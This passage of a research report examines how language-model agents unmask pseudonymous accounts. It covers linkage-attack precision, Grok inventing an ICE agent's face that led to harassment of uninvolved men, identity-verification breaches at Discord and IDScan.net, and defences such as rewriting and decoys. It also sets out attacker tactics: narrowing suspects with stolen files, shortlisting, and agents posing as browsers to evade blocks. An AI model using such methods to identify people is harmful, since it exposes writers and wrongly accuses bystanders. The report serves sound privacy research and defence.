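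Thirty evaluators tried to tell Wen and Li's synthetic interviews from real ones and were right 49.3% of the time, no better than guessing. So the synthetic interviews sound real, but their facts come from web pages about people who publicize themselves, and many real interviewees have no such pages. That difference matters because finding the right page was the hard part. Once the person's name appeared in an agent's search results, the agent gave the right answer 91% of the time, but even the most successful configuration retrieved the name for only 53% of the interviews.

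Two of the studies described earlier could test people who had not identified themselves, because someone else knew who they were. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 55% of the unpublished conference reviews, while d'Entremont and colleagues found only 0.094% of the people they looked for in Google's search data. The reviewers were researchers, many of whom had written a lot under their own names, and each review was a continuous piece of expert prose. Google's records contained only short groups of searches.

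Neither rate describes pseudonymous users in general. Desai and colleagues limit their own warning to people who have published enough writing online.

In The Verge's *AI agents unmask anonymous online accounts*, Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute made the broader objection that researchers ran these experiments in laboratory conditions on carefully curated data. Rocher worried that readers might "conclude that privacy is dead", and thought the algorithms still fell far short of what humans can do. Paleka and colleagues' agent has since matched professional investigators on questions about named volunteers, which weakens that comparison, though finding the owner of a hidden account is a different task.

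Rocher cites Satoshi Nakamoto, the inventor of Bitcoin, as a pseudonymous person who has stayed anonymous, with an identity that had remained a mystery for more than a decade. Human investigators had also failed to identify Nakamoto, so the case shows what exceptional care can achieve, but few people who complain about their job on Reddit are that careful.

### When most targets have no match

In the main tests by Lermen and colleagues, every target had a true match in the candidate pool, but a real attacker will often have some targets who don't. For example, if an attacker compares Reddit accounts with LinkedIn profiles, many of the Reddit users will have no LinkedIn profile, and any name the attack gives for them will be wrong.

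Suppose the attacker has *T* targets and a share π of them have a true match. Three rates then determine how many right and wrong names the attack produces:

- TPR, the true positive rate, is another name for recall. The attack correctly identifies π*T* × TPR targets.
- FMR, the false match rate, is the share of targets with a match for whom the attack names somebody else. This adds π*T* × FMR wrong names.
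- FPIR, the false positive identification rate, is the share of targets without a match for whom the attack names anyone at all. There are (1 − π)*T* such targets, so this adds (1 − π)*T* × FPIR wrong names.

Dividing the correct names by the total gives the precision. *T* appears in every term and cancels, which leaves the formula that Lermen and colleagues use:

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR)

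Take an attack with a TPR of 45%, an FMR of 0.5% and an FPIR of 0.1%. The first two rates are close to the results of the LinkedIn test at 99% precision. The third is an assumption, because that test had no targets without a match. With a million targets, the attack would produce these names:

| Targets with a match | Correct names | Wrong names, target has a match | Wrong names, target has no match | Precision |
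|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 450,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 98.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 4,500 | 50 | 990 | 81.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 45 | fewer than 1 | about 1,000 | 4.3% |

The three rates are the same in every row. In the last row, the attack wrongly names someone for one in 1,000 of the targets without a match, but there are 999,900 of those targets and only 100 people to find, so wrong names outnumber right ones. Screening for a rare disease has the same problem, because even an accurate test can give more false alarms than true diagnoses. An attacker can demand more confidence before accepting a name, which removes wrong names but also loses some right ones.

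### The claim about one match in 10,000

Lermen and colleagues report that their attacks on the split Reddit histories still had a recall of at least 9% at 90% precision when only one target in 10,000 had a match. They added 5,000 Reddit users whose later halves were not in the pool, measured the three rates, and used the formula to calculate precision for smaller values of π. They did this only for versions of the attack without the tournament, because a tournament's rankings depend on which targets take part.

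A sample of 5,000 targets is far too small to establish that the attack would reach 9% recall at 90% precision if only one target in 10,000 had a match. Among a million targets, 100 would have a match, and the attack would correctly name nine of them. To keep precision at 90%, it could then give only one wrong name for the nearly one million targets without a match. A single false match among the 5,000 in the test would correspond to 200 wrong names per million targets, which would lower precision to about 4%. The reported result is therefore possible only if the attack made no false matches in the test at the chosen confidence threshold.

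When FPIR is zero, the last term of the formula disappears and π cancels out. The calculated precision then stays the same no matter how rare matches become, so recall levelled off at about 9%.

But the true rate may not be zero just because none of 5,000 people received a false match. If it were 0.06%, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none:

(1 − 0.0006)⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

At that rate, a million targets would produce about 600 wrong names and nine right ones, a precision of about 1.5%. To rule out rates above one in a million with the same confidence, researchers would need to test about three million targets who have no true match and get no false matches.

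The true precision is probably nearer to the low end. Recall at 90% precision is measured at the loosest threshold that reaches 90%, and here that threshold must be just above the highest score of any target without a match. A new target without a match would have about a 1 in 5,000 chance of scoring higher than all the earlier ones, which again gives a precision of about 4%.

An appendix to the paper gives another reason for doubt. The researchers ranked targets by how similar each target's embedding was to that of its closest candidate. This ranking was barely better than a random order at placing targets with a true match above those without one. Yet a recall of 9% without false matches requires about 450 correctly matched targets to rank above all 5,000 that have no match. If the attack used these similarities as its confidence scores, both results can be true only if nearly all of the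 ranking's advantage over a random order is at the very top.

Lermen and colleagues caution that the measure has high variance when matches are rare, and that accurate estimates for the full attack would take many more runs than they could carry out. They only conjecture that models can find the few identifiable people among many who are not identifiable.

The test does support a more modest claim. Even if the false match rate for targets without a match were 0.06%, the method could still reach 9% recall at 90% precision if roughly 6% or more of the targets had a match. Many attackers have targets at least that likely to have a match. An employer who reads an anonymous review on Glassdoor, a site where people rate their workplaces, can assume that the writer is a current or former employee, so the list of candidates is short and almost certainly includes the writer. The rarity of matches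 therefore protects people much less from an employer than from a stranger searching the whole internet. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) quotes Piper's warning that companies will soon be able to paste such a review into an AI and learn who wrote it.

### Shortlists and wrong names

An attacker who can check several people doesn't need high precision. In the last row of the table above, about one name in 23 is correct, a precision of 4%. The cheaper investigations by Paleka and colleagues cost 16 dollars per person, so investigating 23 people would cost about 370 dollars. If those investigations were enough to tell which person owned the account, an attack with this precision would still be useful.

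Such an attacker may not need the reasoning stage, since search alone usually put the right candidate in the top 15 in the split-history test. An employer could check those 15 names against a shift rota that no outsider can see, and a police force could question all 15 people.

With this approach, the other people on the list may lose a job or receive threats over something a stranger wrote, and they would have difficulty proving that the account is not theirs. An attacker who wants to frighten critics may not care which of the 15 wrote the post.

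Agents often give a definite answer when they are wrong. Wen and Li found that when the right name had appeared in the search results but the agent gave a different answer, 82% of the time it named a specific person who had nothing to do with the interview. A model's stated confidence is also more reliable for some groups than for others. Of the names that models gave with high confidence, 90% were correct for professors but only 48% for actors. An attacker who had tested the method on professors would badly overestimate how well it worked on actors.

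Wen and Li have not published the names they matched to Anthropic's interviews, partly because a mistaken match could implicate the wrong person. Others may be less careful, especially when a wrong match comes with a persuasive explanation.

### Documented cases in 2025 and 2026

Few documented cases from these two years involve an AI system doing what the tests measure. In the clearest case of people using AI to unmask someone, they worked from a face rather than an account, and they identified the wrong person.

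In January 2026 a masked agent of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. Users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to "unmask" the agent in images from the scene. NPR (2026) reported that the resulting picture of a bare face spread within hours. Grok could not recover what the mask hid, so it generated a plausible face. An expert told NPR that images enhanced this way may look clear but have no value for identifying anyone.

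A false name circulated with the picture. Tuquero (2026), in *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent*, found that a man with this name owned a gun shop in Missouri and had never been to Minnesota. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1334* reports that at least two uninvolved men allegedly suffered harassment and damage to their reputations. According to an update to Gizmodo's *Stop Using AI to Unmask the ICE Agent Who Killed Renee Good*, the *Minnesota Star Tribune* identified the agent as someone else the day after the shooting.

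The Grok case shows what can happen when a system gives an answer without evidence and the public then looks for a person who fits. It was not a linkage attack, because Grok had no records to compare and no pool of candidates.

Counts of AI incidents can exaggerate how often real attacks happen because they can include research. *AI Large Language Models Enable Mass Online Deanonymization, Threatening User Privacy* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, concerns the study by Lermen and colleagues rather than an attack on anyone. Its AI-generated summary gives the success rate as "up to 90% accuracy". In the Hacker News test, 90% was the precision, the share of the agent's identifications that were correct, and the agent identified only 67% of the users.

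Many pseudonymous users are identified without a language model. A court order or subpoena can force a platform to hand over an account's registration details and internet addresses. Technical mistakes can also expose users. In 2024 the economist Florian Ederer and two colleagues exploited a weakness in how an anonymous forum for economists generated usernames, and recovered the internet addresses behind 66% of its posts. Such cases are not evidence that language models have made deanonymization more common.

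Governments use AI on social media, though the known examples are closer to profiling than to unmasking. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (2026) cites reports that the United States used AI in early 2025 to review student visa holders' accounts under the "Catch and Revoke" programme. The government already knew who these students were and wanted to know what they had posted.

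Privacy International, a campaign group, also investigated British intelligence agencies. It concluded that they appear to use AI to analyse vast amounts of public and private data and to map people's relationships. Because the agencies work almost entirely in secret, the group inferred this from leaked documents, procurement requests and vague public statements.

The small number of known cases is weak evidence that attacks are rare. Ko and colleagues used an agent to name ten people from old AOL searches. They argue that this result suggests a larger risk than the few publicized examples imply, although they had picked unusually revealing search histories. A stalker or employer who unmasks someone also has little reason to reveal how, and the person affected may never find out whether a model was involved.

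## What have identity verification schemes leaked, and what would that add to an attack?

Identity checks create records that can reveal who is behind a pseudonym with little or no guesswork. Thieves have taken such records in several countries since 2011. A stolen record is much more useful to them if it contains a username as well as a legal name.

### What a record contains and who keeps it

To check a user, a site or verification provider may photograph an official document, read its text and compare its picture with a selfie. It can then store all of this or only the result. Some providers can also add information of their own. *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software* (Gioino, 2026) reports that researchers counted 269 kinds of check in the software of Persona, which verifies ages for Roblox and OpenAI. These include comparing faces with watchlists and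 looking for press coverage that links someone to terrorism or espionage. Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, replied that the checks are optional and a client would not necessarily need them all.

A site can check a user's age without telling the verification provider the username. It sends the provider a random reference number, and the provider returns "over 18" with the same number. But if the site stores that number beside the username and the provider stores it beside the user's identity document, anyone who obtains both files can match usernames to documents. Appeals are riskier because a user who disputes the result may send a support worker a document and an account name in the same message.

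Many companies keep ID scans for a long time or don't say how long. *Lawmakers Probe Data Security at ID Verification Firms* (Krebs, 2026) reports that The Industry Group, which tracks makers of ID scanners, examined 26 vendors in September 2026 and found that ten published nothing about how long they store images. Craig Keefner, an analyst at the group, says the industry treats a scan as "a record to be archived" when it needs only a yes or no. IDScan.net keeps every record by default, and its business customers can set a time limit or store nothing only on the more expensive plans.

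American law does little to limit how long companies keep scans of identity documents. At least 27 states require age checks for online pornography, but Keefner says those laws do little to stop companies from keeping the scans indefinitely. Arizona is an exception and forbids adult sites from keeping the document. Illinois requires cannabis shops to scan every customer's ID but doesn't limit how long they can keep the image. Texas requires companies to destroy biometric identifiers, such as measurements of a face, within a year, but that rule doesn't cover a photograph of a licence.

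When a company promises to delete users' data, they have no practical way to check that it has. Early in 2026, the chat service Discord tested Persona on some British users. Discord told them on its help page that Persona would store their information for up to seven days, while Song told Gioino that Persona deleted it immediately after each check.

### South Korea's real-name rule

South Korean law once required websites to keep identity data. Legislators introduced the real-name rule in January 2007, after several incidents in which anonymous posters had exposed people's identities and abused them. Large sites had to verify who users were before letting them post on public message boards. Users could still appear under a pseudonym, but the site had to be able to identify them.

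The Constitutional Court of Korea's *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5, Paragraph 1, Sub-paragraph 2* (2012) describes how this worked. Most sites relied on credit-rating agencies, which checked a user's name against details such as a phone number or resident registration number, which the state assigns to each resident. At first the rule covered portals and video-sharing sites with at least 300,000 users a day, and news sites with at least 200,000. In 2009 the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 for every kind of site, and the number of sites covered rose from 37 to 153.

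A site had to keep the identity data until six months after the post came down, so if a post stayed online for ten years, the site had to store the writer's identity for ten and a half.

In July 2011 SK Communications, which ran the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld, announced that hackers had stolen the data of about 35 million users, in a country of about 49 million people. Yoon reported in the Korea Times that week that the regulator called it the country's biggest data breach. The hackers took names, usernames, email addresses and phone numbers, along with passwords and resident registration numbers that the company had encoded. AP's *SKorea* (2011) also lists user IDs and names among the stolen data. Anyone with the file could therefore look up a username and read the owner's name without decoding the registration numbers. These reports appeared within days of the theft, too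 early to show how anyone used the data.

The law firm blog Inside Privacy argued that the real-name rule had made the breach worse, and reported that the government was already planning to abolish it. Global Voices' *South Korea* (2012) quotes a Korean magazine's view that the policy had turned the country's websites into prime targets for hackers.

According to the court, the regulator regarded social networks as private spaces and exempted them, so the rule may not have applied to Cyworld. The rule did cover portals like Nate if they were large enough, but SK Communications may have had its own reasons for collecting real names. The breach is therefore good evidence that storing usernames beside legal identities is dangerous, but weaker evidence that the law caused the company to do so.

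On August 23, 2012, all eight judges of the Constitutional Court voted to strike down the rule, according to Lee (2012), *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online*. They accepted the aim of preventing abuse but thought there were less restrictive ways to pursue it, according to the summary in CYRILLA's *Identity Verification System on Internet*. They also saw "no meaningful decline in the number of illegal postings", as quoted by Tokyo Weekender.

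Some real-name checks remained. According to Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2013*, most websites could no longer collect ID numbers, but mobile phone companies still did. A separate rule for message boards during election campaigns stayed in force until the court struck it down too, in 2021. Choi's *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System* reports that the following year the court voted five to four to let public institutions keep verifying who posts on their own boards.

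### Discord's age appeals

Discord is the clearest recent case of documents and usernames leaking together. Most of its users appear under pseudonyms. In 2025 it was trying out age checks using a face scan or an identity document, partly to comply with British law. Users who disputed a result could send a document to customer support.

Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) says an intruder got into the system its support contractor used, and may have seen photographs of official ID from about 70,000 users, which the contractor had used to review appeals about age. The intruder may also have obtained names, usernames, email addresses, IP addresses (the numbers that identify an internet connection) and conversations with support staff. Discord says passwords and users' other messages were not affected.

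Discord blamed the breach on its contractor 5CA. In a statement carried by teiss, 5CA denied that it had been hacked and said it had never handled government IDs for Discord. The email company Proton reports that 5CA did acknowledge possible human error. Claim Depot, a site about class actions, reports in *Discord Data Breach Exposes Goventment ID Numbers* (2025) that the intruder used a contractor's compromised device and had access from September 20 to 22.

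Discord and the hackers also disagree about how much was taken. SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach* reports that the hackers claimed to have more than two million photographs of identity documents. The A.V. Club's *Discord Issues an Update on Its September Data Breach* gives the exact figure they claimed, 2,185,151, and says they also claimed 521,000 support tickets about age. Discord said the hackers had exaggerated these numbers to extort money. If all the photographs came from the 70,000 users, each user would have sent about 31, so either most of the images show something other than identity documents or Discord's count is much too low. Only the 70,000 figure has been confirmed.

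The stolen documents probably did not need to be in the support system. Redact, which has an interest in the subject because it sells software for deleting old posts, notes that Discord's newer automated check deleted documents after use, while images from manual appeals remained in that system. The published accounts describe an extortion attempt but do not report that anyone used a stolen document to unmask a user. Discord later delayed its wider age checks because of privacy concerns. Telecompaper's *Discord rolls out age checks with new verification options* reports that when Discord resumed them in September 2026, it offered several methods that need neither a face scan nor a document.

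### The driver's licences from IDScan.net

The largest case of 2026 involved checks that businesses made in person. Car rental firms, cannabis shops and entertainment venues use IDScan.net's equipment to scan customers' documents and upload them to its cloud. On August 31, 2026, a source told the security journalist Brian Krebs about a site called Nexus, which was selling scans of more than 153 million American and Canadian driver's licences and had used Krebs's licence as its free sample. Krebs (2026) broke the story the next day in *FBI Probes Service Selling 153M+ Drivers Licenses*.

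They said the scans came from an active breach at "a major identity verification company", which they did not name. But many of the scans had a date and time. Krebs got permission from more than a dozen friends and relatives to search for their licences and found nine. All nine people had travelled on or close to the date of their scan, and several had rented a car from Hertz. The times on Krebs's scan and his mother's were seconds apart, and the two had handed their licences to the same Hertz clerk together. Another victim had shown a licence at a cannabis shop. IDScan.net listed Hertz as a customer and had announced an agreement with the shop's owner.

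IDScan.net's *Notification of Data Security Incident* (2026) confirms that an intruder had access to part of the company's cloud from April 4 to September 2, 2026. The data involved may include names, contact details, birth dates and document numbers. *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver's license scans* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the company posted a first version of the notice on September 4 and told search engines not to list the page.

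IDScan.net told the Illinois authorities that the breach affected 13 to 15 million people, according to *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach* (Whittaker, 2026). That is about a tenth of the number of licences on Nexus. Both figures could be right, because the sellers counted scans, and someone who often visits a cannabis shop may have been scanned dozens of times. IDScan.net's equipment makes over 21 million checks a month.

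Still, Krebs's search suggests that the company's estimate is low. Fifteen million people would be about one in 20 adults in the United States and Canada, so he could have expected to find perhaps one of the people he searched for, but he found nine. His friends and relatives are not a random sample, and people who travel and rent cars are more likely to be in the data, which explains some of the difference but perhaps not all of it. The company said it had not seen all the stolen data, and it did not explain how it arrived at its figure.

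The sellers also claimed to have been copying data for more than a year. Krebs's scan dates from June 2025, ten months before the company says the intruder got in. This doesn't prove the sellers' claim, because under the company's default setting the scan would still have been stored when the intruder arrived. In that case, the company had kept the scan for many months after the car rental counter needed it. The casino company Caesars Entertainment told Krebs that it had stopped using the service in February 2025 and had never authorized IDScan.net to retain its data.

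IDScan.net says it knows of no misuse, although offering stolen licences for sale is itself a misuse. Nexus went offline soon after Krebs's report, and it isn't clear who has copies of the licences. Larry Baldwin, a researcher at the security firm Cybera, warned Krebs about the danger to people in hiding, such as those who have fled a violent partner. They may have changed their names and moved to another town, but image-matching software could still recognize their faces.

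The scans contain no usernames, so they do not directly reveal who is behind any online account. In November a bipartisan group of members of Congress wrote to IDScan.net and four other companies, including Persona, to ask how they store, share and delete such data.

### Smaller and less certain cases

In May 2024, records leaked from a system that the technology contractor Outabox had supplied to check visitors' identity at Australian bars and clubs. In a report that Masnick, Cushing and Bode list in their *data breach* archive, the technology blog Techdirt noted that the news came hours after the government had approved a trial of online age checks. Like the licences from IDScan.net, such records can show that someone visited a place, but they don't contain an online pseudonym.

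A month later, Techdirt's *Yet Another ID Verification Service Breached* (2024) reported a breach at AU10TIX, which checked identities for Uber, TikTok and others. A set of staff login details had leaked, and anyone who found them could have viewed users' records. There is no public confirmation that anyone copied the records, so this was an exposure, which is less serious than a confirmed theft.

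Tea, an app on which women warn each other about men they have dated, confirmed in July 2025 that intruders had reached an old storage system containing about 72,000 images, including about 13,000 selfies and identity documents that users had submitted to verify their accounts. Tea had told users it would delete these pictures after the check. Some of the stolen images circulated on the message board 4chan. An identity document from this collection reveals that its owner joined the app, which could put her in danger even if nobody can tell what she wrote there.

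The Persona case of February 2026 received a lot of attention but involved no known leak of users' records. Researchers found nearly 2,500 of the company's software files on a publicly accessible server. Song said they were a more readable version of code that every user's browser already downloads. The files showed what Persona could check but did not identify anyone.

In October 2026 a thief copied data about as many as 28 million Discord accounts from Double Counter, a service that helps people who run Discord communities keep out unwanted accounts. *Popularna usługa weryfikacji kont na Discordzie została zhakowana* (Jung, 2026), a Polish news report, calls it an account verification service, but it does not appear to have held identity documents. *Double Counter Breach Exposes Data Tied to 28 Million Discord Accounts* (Kicevski, 2026) reports that the thief got in through an analytics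 tool the company had left running on an old server and spent nearly six hours in its systems. The company says the stolen records include some account IDs and usernames, IP addresses and rough locations for 27 million accounts, and email addresses for one million. The thief also advertised through Double Counter's own Discord account in about 50 large communities and charged more than $7,300 to three payment cards.

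### What known breaches cannot show

We can't tell from these cases how often verification schemes leak, because nobody publishes figures on how many providers there are, how much they store and how many have lost data. A provider that deletes each document after a few seconds has little data to leak, and journalists don't report the years in which it leaks nothing.

Some thefts also stay secret. IDScan.net did not notice the intruder for about five months, and learned of the breach from outsiders after the thieves had started advertising. If the thieves had kept the scans for themselves, the company might still not know. So the lack of a known breach is only weak evidence that a provider is secure.

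Companies have repeatedly lost stored documents in breaches, sometimes after they had finished using them, and schemes that store documents will probably lose more. Masnick concludes from cases like these that "There is no safe age verification," but the breaches don't establish this for schemes that never collect documents, which need separate consideration.

### What a leaked record adds to an attack

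The value of a language model to an attacker depends on what the stolen file leaves out:

| What the file contains | Example | What it reveals by itself | What a model could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Username and legal identity | Discord's support tickets | Who owns the account | The owner's other accounts |
| Legal identity only | IDScan.net's licences | That someone used a service | Which account is theirs |
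| Username, rough location and perhaps an email address | Double Counter's records | Where the user probably lives | The owner's name |

In an invented example, Anna Berg lives in a region with a million adults. She writes as "greylag" on a local forum for people in debt, which required all 10,000 of its members to show a driver's licence. She also writes about an illness as "tideline" on another site, which has never checked who she is. Then someone steals the forum's verification file.

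Suppose first that the file lists usernames. The thief searches for "greylag" and finds Anna's name, birth date and address. This takes a second and needs no model. Careful writing would have protected her against the attacks by Lermen and colleagues, but it doesn't help here, because the search works even if she has never revealed anything about herself in a post.

A model can then compare greylag's posts with accounts on other sites, and may find that tideline has the same job, the same unusual hobby and a sister in the same city. If the match is correct, it connects Anna's name to her posts about her illness, even though the site where she wrote them never had her name and never leaked any data. Whether this step works depends on how much the accounts have in common. In the test with split Reddit histories, the attack linked 67% of accounts at 90% precision, but Anna's accounts are less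 likely to be linked because she keeps her two subjects apart.

The file also helps an attacker who starts with tideline. Without it, the attacker might link tideline to greylag and then have to find out who greylag is. If each step independently works half the time, both work a quarter of the time. The stolen file makes the second step certain, so the attacker succeeds half the time. The attacker could also spend about 100 dollars on a dossier like those Paleka and colleagues produced, with less risk of ordering one on the wrong person.

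Now suppose that the file contains the licences but no usernames. The attacker who wants to unmask greylag has 10,000 names to consider instead of a million. If the trend from the LinkedIn test applied here, recall at 90% precision would rise from about 45% to about 63%. That is a useful gain but far less than a file with usernames would provide. (The LinkedIn test searched for accounts, not names, so the figures are only a rough guide.)

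The licences may help more than this, because they contain exact birth dates and addresses, which public profiles often lack. Suppose greylag once mentioned turning 40 in March, and a model inferred her town from remarks about a ferry. If the 10,000 members' birth dates are spread evenly over 50 years, or 600 months, and the members are spread evenly over ten towns, about 17 would have been born in the same month and year as her, and fewer than two of those would live in her town. Among the region's million adults, the same two facts would leave about 167 people. Sweeney carried out the same attack with a voter list, except that here a model infers missing details from the posts.

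A file without usernames also shows who used the service. Anna's employer has 5,000 staff in the region and wants to know which of them write on the debt forum. About 1% do, which is the match rate. With the error rates assumed in the earlier calculation, the employer would correctly find the accounts of 22 or 23 people and wrongly attribute accounts to about five others, most of whom had never joined the forum. With the stolen file, the employer can first pick out the 50 employees who appear in it and search only for their accounts. The match rate rises to 100%, and the wrong attributions almost disappear. Precision rises from 81% to 99% with the same model.

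The employer has also learned something harmful without finding any of their accounts, since the file shows which 50 employees sought help with debt. People who use a debt forum or a dating app may want to keep even their membership secret.

Records such as Double Counter's fall in between. A rough location narrows the pool of possible owners, and an email address may contain the owner's name. Two accounts with the same IP address may belong to one person, two members of a family, or two of the thousands of customers on the same mobile network. A model could compare the text posted from each account to judge which explanation is most likely.

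A verification record can be wrong too. If a teenager used a parent's licence, the parent's name would appear beside the teenager's account. An attacker who trusts the record would attribute to the parent everything the model links to that account, and would have little reason to doubt the name because it came from an official document.

Stolen files remain useful for a long time because people can't change their birth date and seldom change their name. Someone who kept a copy of the Discord documents could use a model released years from now to look for the owners' other accounts, including any opened after the theft.

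Nobody appears to have published a test of language models on leaked verification data, so the size of these effects is unknown. Researchers have good reasons not to use stolen passports, but they could run a similar test with volunteers or invented records. The nearest evidence comes from Paleka and colleagues, whose agent could use paid services that search leaked data. They measured the agent's success with all its sources together, so their results don't show how much the leaks contributed. The agent's main task was also to profile people whose names it already had.

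## Which defences reduce the risk, and by how much?

People who write publicly, the sites that host their writing and the companies whose models process it can all still try to reduce the risk of deanonymization. Researchers have measured the effects of only a few of these defences. The best-tested one, having a model rewrite the text, prevented between a tenth and nearly two thirds of correct identifications, depending on the kind of text.

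### Posting less and keeping accounts apart

The evidence for posting less comes from comparing people who already post a lot with people who don't. Claude Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 69% of comments by the most active Reddit users, but only 13% of those by occasional posters. Desai and colleagues did not ask anyone to cut down, so these figures don't show how much a heavy poster would reduce their risk by posting less. Even if someone stops posting, a model trained on ten years of their comments retains what it learned from them.

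The number of posts also only roughly indicates how much a model has learned about someone. Among accounts with similar activity, Claude Opus 5.5 identified 17% to 56% of those it rated as familiar and at most 14% of the others.

Shorter texts seem safer. Fable 5.2 named the author of 4 of the 29 stories under 500 words and 13 of the 30 over 4,000 words. Some of that difference may come from who writes long stories, since the sample also included excerpts from novels.

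Keeping accounts apart probably helps more. In the film test by Lermen and colleagues, accounts with only one film in common were far harder to link than accounts with many. Someone who wants to keep a second account separate should therefore avoid mentioning the same subjects or personal facts, such as an unusual job, on both accounts. This takes discipline, because a careless remark stays visible for as long as the post is online.

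Desai and colleagues point out that deleting old posts doesn't remove anything from the weights of existing models, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Deletion could still help against an agent that searches the live web, and against future models, provided nobody has kept a copy. Nobody appears to have measured either effect. The Chinese technology site ifanr suggests closing unused accounts and tightening privacy settings, but adds that people have little control over what others upload about them.

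### Rewriting a text with a model

To test whether rewriting hides an author, Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon revise texts so that the style was harder to recognize but the content and meaning stayed the same. It rewrote each text twice. Opus 5.5 and Gemini then tried to name the authors of both versions, and the researchers averaged the results:

| Texts | Model naming the authors | Correct before | Correct after | Reduction |
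|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private reviews | Both | about 41% | about 15% | over 60% |
| Reddit comments | Opus 5.5 | 16.8% | 10.4% | 38% |
| Reddit comments | Gemini | 10.0% | 6.9% | 31% |
| Published reviews | Both | 21–24% | about 15% | roughly a third |
| Stories | Gemini | 18.6% | 15.8% | 15% |
| Papers | Opus 5.5 | 34.7% | 31.4% | 10% |

The differences probably depend on how much the content alone reveals about the writer. A paper describes its authors' own project and builds on their earlier work, and a rewrite leaves both in place. Many people could have reviewed the same paper, so identifying a reviewer depends more on wording.

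Rewriting also protects well-known writers least. In the test, 34 stories had authors that Opus 5.5 rated as very familiar. It named the author of 32 from the original text and of 27 or 28 from the rewritten text. The table may overstate how well rewriting protects everyone else, because Fable 5.2 was not one of the attackers. Fable 5.2 named more authors than Opus 5.5 or Gemini from original texts, and it would probably do so from rewritten texts too.

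The effect is much larger when AI seems to have written the whole text. A detector labelled 770 of the study's 1,559 published reviews as AI-generated, and the models named the reviewer for only 1% to 4% of these. Opus 5.5 named the reviewer for 28% of the rest.

This comparison is not a controlled test of AI writing as a defence, because the two groups of reviews came from different people. The models may have less information about those who leave the writing to AI, and those reviewers may put less of their own expertise into a review. The researchers also told the models to name a human author, which is an odd request for text that reads as machine-written. Still, the gap is large enough that style probably explains part of it, since a review written entirely by a chatbot lacks the reviewer's own spelling and favourite phrases.

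However, rewriting a post with a chatbot leaves its facts in place. If someone rewrites a post about running a small island's only bakery with their sister, the new version may have none of the baker's style, but anyone who knows the island can still name the baker. The attack by Lermen and colleagues would still work almost as well, because it condenses posts into a short profile before searching and so discards most of the wording. Rewriting is therefore a better defence against a model that recognizes writing style than against an agent that searches for a person who matches the facts in the posts.

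Unless the chatbot runs on the writer's own computer, the writer also has to trust the company behind it, which receives the original text, often through an account in the writer's name.

### Taking out the facts

Removing only names and links is not enough to prevent identification. Lermen and colleagues tested an agent on Hacker News users without giving it their names or links, and it identified 67% of them. However, the agent had other details that a careful writer might have cut.

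Staab and colleagues built a more thorough method in *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (2024). One model guesses the author's attributes from the text, as an attacker would, and explains which words gave them away. A model then edits those words, and the process repeats. For the commuter waiting for a "hook turn", the first round would point to that phrase and the second might leave only "a turn". The method protected privacy better than commercial anonymization tools and kept more of the text usable. It can only remove clues that the guessing model notices, so a stronger model may find clues it missed.

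Editing out identifying details can also remove the point of a post. A commuter who is just complaining loses little when the mention of a hook turn is removed, but if the post asks how to make a hook turn safely, the edit removes the question. People often go to forums to discuss something unusual about their situation, such as a rare illness or a dispute with a particular employer, and that same detail can identify them.

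Commercial tools that look for names, addresses and similar identifiers leave much of the information in a text unprotected. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin et al., 2025) found that Microsoft's tool failed to protect 74% of the information in a set of medical texts. This measure counts what an attacker can still infer, so it is stricter than checking whether any names remain.

### Planting false details

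Some people mix false information into what they post. ifanr reports that Paleka and colleagues tried this with one volunteer, using false details that were easy to reverse and unlikely to attract attention. They added a nonexistent girlfriend to a paper's acknowledgements, put a different birth year and home town on social media profiles, and slightly changed the dates of an internship on LinkedIn.

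The profiling agent compared these details with other sources and wrote in its dossier that the person was practising deliberate, mild obfuscation. The invented girlfriend was the only detail that had any effect, and it only made the agent spend 5% more of its budget on checking, which would be five dollars for a dossier at the average cost of about 100 dollars.

A test on one volunteer can't rule out that other lies would work better. The test also made it hard for decoys to succeed, because the agent knew the volunteer's name and could find the truth in records the researchers had not altered. A pseudonymous account may have no such records. If "greylag" falsely claims to live in Leeds and never contradicts it, a search for matching people will start in the wrong city. No published test has measured how much this would lower an attack's recall.

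A convincing lie can also endanger somebody else. If a user falsely claims to be a nurse in Leeds, an attacker may mistake a real nurse there for the user, and that nurse would then have to explain that the account isn't theirs.

### What platforms can limit

Sites can make their users' histories slower to copy. The Decoder, a news site about AI, lists restricting access to user data and detecting automated scraping as possible responses to the attack by Lermen and colleagues, but describes effective countermeasures as hard to find.

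A rate limit caps how many pages a visitor can load in a given time. Copying the roughly 89,000 accounts in the LinkedIn test would take about 25 hours at one profile per second, or two months at one per minute. But someone who wants to unmask a single person needs only that person's posts and perhaps a few dozen other pages, which an ordinary reader might also open in an afternoon. Rate limits therefore make it harder to search a whole site for matches but do almost nothing to protect someone an attacker has already singled out. An attacker can also spread the requests over many internet addresses or buy someone else's copy of the data.

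Blocking AI agents by name is weaker still. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) found that about one in five sites refused a visitor that identified itself as an AI, but most of these refusals vanished when the same agent claimed to be a browser. Sites cannot verify the name an agent gives, so this blocking mainly stops agents that identify themselves truthfully. It also has a drawback for ordinary users, since the refusals changed what agents told them about most of the affected pages.

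Limits on bulk export work better when the site controls the only copy. A platform can stop offering official downloads and data feeds, which contain thousands of complete histories in a convenient format, or it can split up the histories before sharing them. The best evidence that splitting helps comes from the search data that Google must share with its rivals. Google keeps at most three related queries together, and researchers found fewer than one in 1,000 of the people they looked for. The data had other protections too, so it isn't clear how much this one contributed.

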